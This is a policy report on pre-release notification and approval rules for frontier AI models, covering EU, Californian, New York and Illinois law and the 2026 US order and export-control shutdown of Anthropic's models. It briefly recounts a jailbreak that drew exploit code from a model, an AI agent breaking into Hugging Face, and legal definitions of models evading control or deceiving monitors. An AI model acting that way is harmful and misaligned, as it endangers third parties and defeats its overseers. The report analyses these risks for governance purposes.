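# Pre-deployment notification and approval requirements for frontier AI models

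## What notification and approval requirements are

Pre-deployment notification and approval requirements are legal rules that developers of advanced AI models must follow before releasing them. Under a notification requirement, the developer must tell a regulator about the model by a set time. Under an approval requirement, releasing the model is unlawful until an official approves it. The European Union has a notification requirement in force, and California requires developers to publish a report when they release a model. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. In a November 2026 review, Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie found several bipartisan bills in Congress that would impose mandatory duties, but none had become law.

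### Frontier models and the reasons for acting early

The rules concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can write essays, debug software and answer chemistry questions, unlike a narrow model that only plays chess or transcribes speech. Developers train a frontier model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, a little at each step. The computation is so expensive that few organisations can train one.

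The research organisation Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the threshold EU law uses. The list runs to about mid-2025. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI built 23 of the models, and the rest came from firms such as Mistral in France, ByteDance in China and Saudi Aramco. Epoch estimates that only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26, and it marks the Claude figure as speculative. Several developers had published too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch inferred their numbers from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known figures, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

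Most law works after the fact, as when a court awards damages to someone who has been hurt. That approach is poorly suited to the harms that concern legislators regulating frontier AI. California's SB 53 (2025), *Artificial intelligence models: large developers*, is concerned with single incidents in which a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. Damages cannot undo an epidemic, and a developer that has published a model's parameters cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

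These risks were once hypothetical, but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) notes that models have since found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) treats the break-in as a real-world case of the risk that the EU's AI Act was meant to address, though that doesn't show that a rule tied to release would have prevented it.

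Governments may not know what to demand. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that regulates early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. The milder arrangements are appealing partly because they produce evidence without requiring officials to decide much yet.

### Five arrangements, from mildest to strictest

Release, or deployment, means making a model available to people outside the developer. Giving outside testers access does not count as deployment under California's law.

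In a *voluntary review*, the developer chooses to let government testers examine the model and may release the model regardless of what they find. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 follows this pattern. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order provides for government access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, and that it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

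*Public reporting* is a duty to publish information about a model, whether or not a regulator is notified in advance. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish the report before or when they release the model.

*Notification* is a duty to tell the regulator something by a set time, without having to wait for an answer. Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the regulator after a model meets the legal threshold, or after they know that it will.

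A *waiting period* bars the developer from releasing the model for a fixed time after notification. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on 10 November 2026, would require a wait of 30 days, with a possible 30 more, while the National Security Agency (NSA) examines the model.

An *approval* requirement, also called licensing or preclearance, makes it unlawful to release a model until an official permits it. No EU or US federal law in force imposes one on frontier models. The nearest proposal in Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is closer to a moratorium than to a licence. It would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

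Any of the five can come with a *power to block*, meaning legal authority to stop or suspend a release that would otherwise be allowed. The EU combines this power with notification. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

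This is why the ranking by strictness is only rough. A notification duty can constrain a developer quite tightly if the regulator readily orders models withdrawn, and a waiting period can have very little effect if the regulator has no power to act when it ends.

Four questions separate the arrangements more reliably than their names do.

| Arrangement | Who must act first? | Who bears the burden of proof? | What does silence mean? | Who can overrule the decision? |
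|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Nobody; the developer may offer access | Nobody in law; testers must persuade the developer | Release goes ahead | Nobody; the developer decides |
| Public reporting | The developer, by publishing | The state, if it alleges a false or missing report | Release goes ahead | A court, on penalties |
| Notification | The developer, by informing the regulator | The regulator, if it wants to intervene | Release goes ahead | A court, if the regulator intervenes |
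| Waiting period | The developer, by informing the regulator and holding back | The regulator, which needs grounds to object in time | Release becomes lawful when the period ends | A court, if the regulator objects |
| Approval | The developer, by applying | The developer, which must show that the model meets the standard | Release stays unlawful | A court or appeal body, with the model off the market meanwhile |

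Whether a requirement amounts to approval or only a waiting period depends heavily on what happens if the government does not respond. A statute labelled a licensing law is in practice a waiting period if it treats any application as granted after 60 days without an answer. Conversely, a waiting period that officials can extend without limit is in effect an approval requirement. The American AI Security Act mixes the two. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, which is closer to approval, but according to MeriTalk they could release anyway if the government missed its deadline.

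The burden of proof can also be divided between the developer and the regulator. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model crosses the EU threshold but who thinks it poses no systemic risk must provide evidence to be exempted from the law's extra duties. Pointing to planned safety measures is not enough, and the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. However, no developer has to prove to an official that a model is safe before releasing it, and the Commission must act if it wants the model off the market.

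A company that asks a court to overrule a refused licence cannot sell the model while it waits for a ruling, whereas a company challenging a withdrawal order has at least been on the market until the order came. If the Commission intends to reject a developer's arguments, the EU's procedure gives the developer a draft of the decision, access to the file, a right to be heard and written reasons, but none of these suspends the developer's duties.

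### One model under each arrangement

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 60 and make a major update on day 120. The model is large enough that every rule covers it.

Under voluntary review, the regulator knows on day 0 only what the developer has chosen to mention, which may be nothing. If testers get access on day 30, they have 30 days, and by day 60 they may have learned, for example, that the model can break into common office software. They can tell the developer but can't stop the release. The developer decides again whether to invite them to test the day 120 update.

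With public reporting on the Californian pattern, the regulator would normally know little about the model on day 0. It may have some information already, because large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. On day 60 officials read the report when the public does. They can pursue penalties if it is missing or materially false, but they have no say over the release. On day 120 a second report is due if the update is a substantial modification. Under California's SB 53, a large developer explains in its published framework how it decides whether an update qualifies.

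Notification can reach the regulator much earlier. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their computing needs before the main training run begins and to give notice within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. By day 0, the regulator may have known of the model for months. The notice consists mostly of the estimated amount of computing, to two significant figures, and an account of the method. It need not describe what the model can do, since the model may not exist yet. On day 60 the developer releases the model without waiting for approval, and a regulator with the Commission's powers can demand information, ask for access to run its own tests, or order a withdrawal. The developer files no new notice on day 120, because the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, but the developer must keep assessing the model's risks.

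Under the American AI Security Act, the developer must wait 30 days after filing, or 60 if the NSA asks for more time. To be sure of releasing on day 60, it must therefore file on day 0, the day training ends. The bill also requires it to hand over information about its safety tests, which it may not have finished by then. If it files on day 30 instead, it can keep its release date only if the NSA doesn't ask for more time. By day 60, the regulator has examined the model itself and can make recommendations on which release generally depends. The update must go through the same process, so to be sure of releasing it on day 120, the developer must file by day 60. If the update is ready only on day 110, it can go out on day 140 at the earliest after a full review, or on day 170 with an extension.

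Under an approval requirement, a developer must apply to the regulator, providing whatever information the application requires, and may not release the model until the regulator grants permission. If the developer applies on day 0 and has no answer by day 60, it still may not release the model on day 61, so the regulator can keep a model off the market by not acting. If permission comes on day 90, the developer may still supply the approved version on day 120, but an updated version must wait for a separate decision.

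Suppose finally that on day 75, after the model's release, someone discovers that it gives real help with a nerve agent. Under any of these systems, a regulator with a power to block can order the model off the market. The order works if the developer runs the model on its own servers, but if thousands of people have already downloaded it, the order does little more than stop further supply.

### How laws pick their targets

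A duty that begins before release has to identify the covered models before anyone has tested them. Legislators have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability and defends it as a single figure that developers can estimate fairly easily, combining the size of the model with the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is

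training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI put its training at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which by this formula implies about 16 trillion tokens. That is nearly four times the EU's line and well under half of California's.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used for the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications.

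California then divides developers above the compute threshold by revenue. All of them must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Only those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The legislature said it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue indicates which developers can afford to comply, but it is a weak guide to danger. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no sales would escape the heavier duties. The legislature conceded in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

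Fixed thresholds also become outdated as more models exceed them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030 (61 in its low scenario and 528 in its high one). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. The Commission can amend the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from 2027. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments, and the text in force in late July still set the threshold at 10^25.

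Epoch's central projection works out to about one new model a week above California's threshold between 2027 and 2030, not counting updates. A regulator can file that many notices without much trouble, but examining each model for 30 days, or deciding whether to license each one, would require a far larger staff or a higher threshold.

People take four positions on these requirements. Some would keep review voluntary, some want notification and public reporting with no permission needed, some want a waiting period with a power to block release, and some want approval before any release. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much harm a delay of one or six months does, and whether a check at release catches the danger at all when developers use models internally beforehand and change them afterwards. They also disagree about law, including whether American courts would treat a permission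 rule for AI models as a restraint on speech or as ordinary product regulation, and how far a company's claim to secrecy, or the chance that a disclosure exposes particular people and firms, should limit what the state can ask for. Anyone who thinks release is the wrong moment to check has little reason to support a waiting period, but people who think a bad release can't be undone will accept a good deal of delay.

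## The case for voluntary review, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

The Trump administration's stated policy is that developers decide for themselves when to release a model. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, also favours light regulation. So do advocates of "permissionless innovation", a phrase that the policy writer Adam Thierer popularised in a 2014 book. They think people should be free to try new technology by default, and that the law should intervene when someone uses it to do harm.

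### The argument against a legal duty

One argument for voluntary review is that it can change between one model and the next. A legislature that writes a release rule now must set thresholds and procedures while officials still know little about which capabilities are dangerous, and such rules are hard to change later. The EU's ageing compute threshold is a fair example.

Another worry is that limits on releases and exports could slow American firms and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad, as the risk consultancy RANE argued in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A US rule does not delay Chinese developers, so if a Chinese model is nearly as good, the rule burdens American users without keeping the capability from attackers.

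Supporters also think existing law and voluntary testing can achieve most of what mandatory review would. Victims can sue, and prosecutors can charge people who misuse a model. President Trump directed the Attorney General in his order of 2 June 2026 to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also fix problems after release, and it has commercial reasons to do so.

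The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, has a different objection. It argues that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from developers by holding up their revenue. Those concessions might serve the public at first and later restrict speech. This argument would hold even if official review were quick and competent.

The case for voluntary review is quite strong for hosted models whose likely harms can be patched. It is much weaker when the possible harm is an epidemic or when anyone can download the model's parameters.

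### Executive Order 14409 and the testing agreements

The administration set out its voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers and build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency would designate models above a threshold on that benchmark "covered frontier models". The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered.

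Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was covered, give officials access to it, and help them choose "trusted partners" for early use. Officials would have access for up to 30 days before the developer planned to release the model to those partners. The public might have to wait much longer, because the order doesn't limit the time between that release and the public one, though many summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

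Under section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause grants no such power, but it does not forbid officials to use powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court. An essay in Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit scheme without a statute authorizing it, and the order invoked none.

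Keeping the benchmark secret disadvantages developers. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasted the secret benchmark with the EU's public criteria. A developer can work out from its own computing plans whether EU law will cover a model, but it has to ask the US government about the American designation. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

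The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, was already testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. The institute's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, though the Congressional Research Service notes that they provided no public transparency about the tests. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The newsletter SenX AI reported 40 evaluations to that date (*Daily AI News*, 2026).

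These agreements are good evidence that large developers will submit to testing that the law doesn't require, but weaker evidence that anyone else will learn the results. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) wrote that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

### The letter of 12 June

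Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards.

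Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed an export licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes a passage of the letter. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

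Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement only for foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The requirement therefore worked as a worldwide recall, though Lutnick had not explicitly ordered one. It was also an approval requirement, but it applied to a single company and began after release.

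The administration and Anthropic disagree about what justified the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised concerns about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

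Anthropic gave more detail at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that's right, the shutdown denied American users something a Chinese competitor already offered, much as opponents of release rules would predict. But these are the company's own tests of one technique, and they don't show what else a determined attacker could have got out of Fable.

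Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive had taken the matter to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that does this work. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still leave a risk that officials won't accept, but it would help to see the evaluation.

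Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked for it. In a letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked Lutnick twelve questions. These included whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back.

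### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but it went only to organisations the government had vetted, whereas anyone could buy access to Fable.

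He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Spencer Fane counts 18 days offline and De Mooy counts 19. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic also promised the government that, for models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and supply computing power for government research. It would also report significant jailbreaks. DW reported, based on the 30 June letter seen by Reuters, that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among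 other conditions. Anthropic had already been testing its models with the government, and it made these additional voluntary commitments while its main product was off the market or only just returning.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited two legal grounds.

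One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground is hard to apply to everyone the letter covered. The rule concerns named countries and military intelligence, while the letter covered all foreign persons, even a Canadian paralegal. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but they found no precedent for using it to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person worldwide.

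A harder question is whether giving someone access to a model is an export at all. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user receives neither, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Mayer Brown lawyers also cite three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that take the same position. They point to a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

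Commerce could answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. Commerce could argue that if access lets a competitor copy much of a model's capability, giving access is close enough to handing the model over. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations exempt that version from the rule on foreigners inside the country. This is a decent reply, though a court might think the scale of distillation makes a difference.

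The letter's licence requirement was easier to justify for Anthropic's foreign engineers, at least those who work directly with the parameters. The essay concedes that such access probably is a release of technology. If Lutnick had limited the requirement to those engineers, customers could have kept using both models.

The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency review that licences do, and that this one didn't need it.

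Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, and that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials" of the kind that Congress has exempted from sanctions law. Whether such an order is also a prior restraint on speech is a separate constitutional question. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the court with little to vacate. No ruling on the merits appears to have followed, so BIS could use the same legal theory again.

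### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model was due while Fable was still offline. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's shutdown (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public.

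OpenAI called the limited launch voluntary. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, it wrote that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) described a stricter arrangement, in which the government approved each of the around 20 launch partners. Axios also reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not on those terms.

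CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but section 3(c) does not go that far.

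It is unclear how much the Anthropic letter influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI began cooperating before the letter, so fear of export controls can't fully explain its cooperation. But the severe terms came two weeks after Lutnick had shown what he could do to a model already on sale.

### The unpublished framework and the Accord

The order's 60-day period ended at the start of August. The administration reportedly finished the framework then but decided not to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments.

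De Mooy accepts that reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities before release is reasonable, but objects that outsiders can't tell how this review works. The order allows up to 30 days, but the GPT-5.6 launch left it unclear when that period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it ends. About 100 organisations have early access, with no published criteria for choosing them. A developer that disagrees with a finding has no stated way to appeal. She doesn't think the government needs to leave these rules unclear to keep its methods secret. She cites export control, where the government has for decades published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

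On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the Accord. As the AP describes it, the Accord covers how companies supervise themselves and leaves open who decides when a model is released.

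### Permission without rules, or an emergency measure

Critics on the left and the right concluded from the summer's events that the government was in effect requiring approval for frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without a statute or published rules. The centre worries that an administration could show favouritism by naming one political party a trusted partner and leaving out the other, or by holding back one company's model while a competitor launched. On the right, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), had predicted when Trump signed the order that its voluntary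 programme would be an involuntary approval regime in practice, and by 26 June considered the prediction correct.

The defence of the June order is that it responded to an emergency. Officials believed that a newly released model posed a serious security risk, used the legal tool they had, and withdrew the order within three weeks, once the company had responded. No law requires OpenAI or any other company to submit a model for review, and the companies continued to make their own decisions. Some critics concede part of this. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits.

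Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made the defence harder to sustain by telling Congress that a company that declines voluntary review may face a mandatory restriction. Representative Ami Bera had asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignores the route in the June order, and that the industry is now aware of this. On his account, the letter to Anthropic responded to one jailbreak but was also meant as a lesson for other companies.

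None of this refutes the original argument for leaving release to developers. Someone who distrusts official permission can fairly point to June, when the government shut down a product used around the world at about 90 minutes' notice, on evidence it didn't publish. But that person ought to want limits on the export-control power as well, since a voluntary scheme offers little protection while officials can still use that power. De Mooy suggests one such limit, a maximum length for review, after which release would go ahead unless the government named a legal authority for stopping it and gave its reasons. Anthropic wants to go further than the voluntary position allows. Even in its statement on the night of the shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

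## The case for notification and public reporting without permission

The events of June 2026 suggest a compromise in which a notification or reporting law gives the state information but no veto. Officials had good reason to want to know what Fable 5 could do, but outsiders could not check the officials' grounds for forcing it offline.

California's SB 53 is the leading American example. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, argued in February 2026 that it promotes transparency without impeding innovation and would make a good national standard. His earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, and would have clarified their liability for harm. Several of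 those developers fiercely opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He signed SB 53 as a compromise a year later, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts.

### Information without a veto

Unless the law requires developers to report, officials know only what developers choose to tell them, and those who disclose the least may be the ones officials most need to hear from. In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

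A reporting duty also makes it riskier for a company to mislead people. Consumer-protection law already covers some misleading statements, but a company can avoid it by saying nothing. Under SB 53, a large developer has to describe its risk assessments, and the state can seek a penalty if the description is materially false. An engineer who knows that a model failed a safety test can also compare the published description with what happened and dispute it if it is wrong. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

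Supporters see the lack of a veto as an advantage. Officials who can't delay a release can't demand favours for allowing it, which was the James Madison Institute's worry about White House vetting. They also can't block a product by ignoring an application. Legislators' mistakes do less harm too. If the threshold is set too low, a reporting law makes the developers of some harmless models write unnecessary reports, while an approval law keeps those models off the market until an official reviews them.

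The approach's slogan, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). As Ziosi and colleagues explain it, the state trusts companies to design safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while government bodies check their claims. SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification.

### What California requires

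In the transparency report that California requires at release, a smaller developer need give only basic facts. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It can include all of this in its system card, the technical document commonly published with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

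SB 53 lets a developer publish the report when it releases the model, so the report doesn't give a regulator advance notice. The state may learn more, and earlier, from the summaries that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services about the risks of using their models internally. These are due every three months by default, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records law. However, the office receives only the developer's summary of its own assessment, and SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the underlying test results.

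Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt, and it covers harm large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

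Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. The grounds include a missing document, an unreported incident, a false statement and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, which makes the framework legally binding. Enforcement is weaker because the developer writes the framework and can change it at will, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It is also weaker because the penalty clause covers only large developers. SB 53 also forbids smaller companies above the compute threshold from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but sets no fine if they do.

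### What New York and Illinois added

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, which the New York State Senate published as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows SB 53 on thresholds, release reports and internal-use summaries. It is stricter on some details. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, and it needs the regulator's agreement to send internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Each repeat violation can bring a $3 million penalty.

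New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. To register, a developer only has to file the statement and pay its share of the office's costs. Unlike a licensing scheme, the amendment gives officials no safety test to apply and no grounds for refusing a complete filing. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three people to contact, but doesn't list its models. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership or other material details change.

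A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough for the duty to apply. The fee-sharing may matter more than the fine, because reports are useful only if somebody competent reads them, and the fees give New York's office money for staff. SB 53 has no such levy. The office can also consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, so the duties may grow without another vote in the legislature.

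Illinois enacted SB 315, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the summer of 2026. The law requires a transparency report before or at deployment, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the summaries must be machine-readable to make claims about a model easier to check. Large developers must send summaries of internal-use risk to the state's emergency management agency. They must also report critical incidents to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

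Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the Act's framework requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate in the United States. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must give it to the agency and the Attorney General and publish a summary and a redacted version, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois developers must also register, on terms much like New York's, with annual renewal and the same $1,000 daily penalty, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft.

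### The European notice and model report

The two-week notice under Article 52 of the EU AI Act can reach the European Commission months before a model's release, earlier than any of the American release reports, but it describes little more than the model's size. A fuller account comes later under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that developers can sign to show that they meet the Act's duties. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They describe the model, the risks they examined and the safeguards they adopted, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the EU market, but the AI Office can accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business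 days for the rest.

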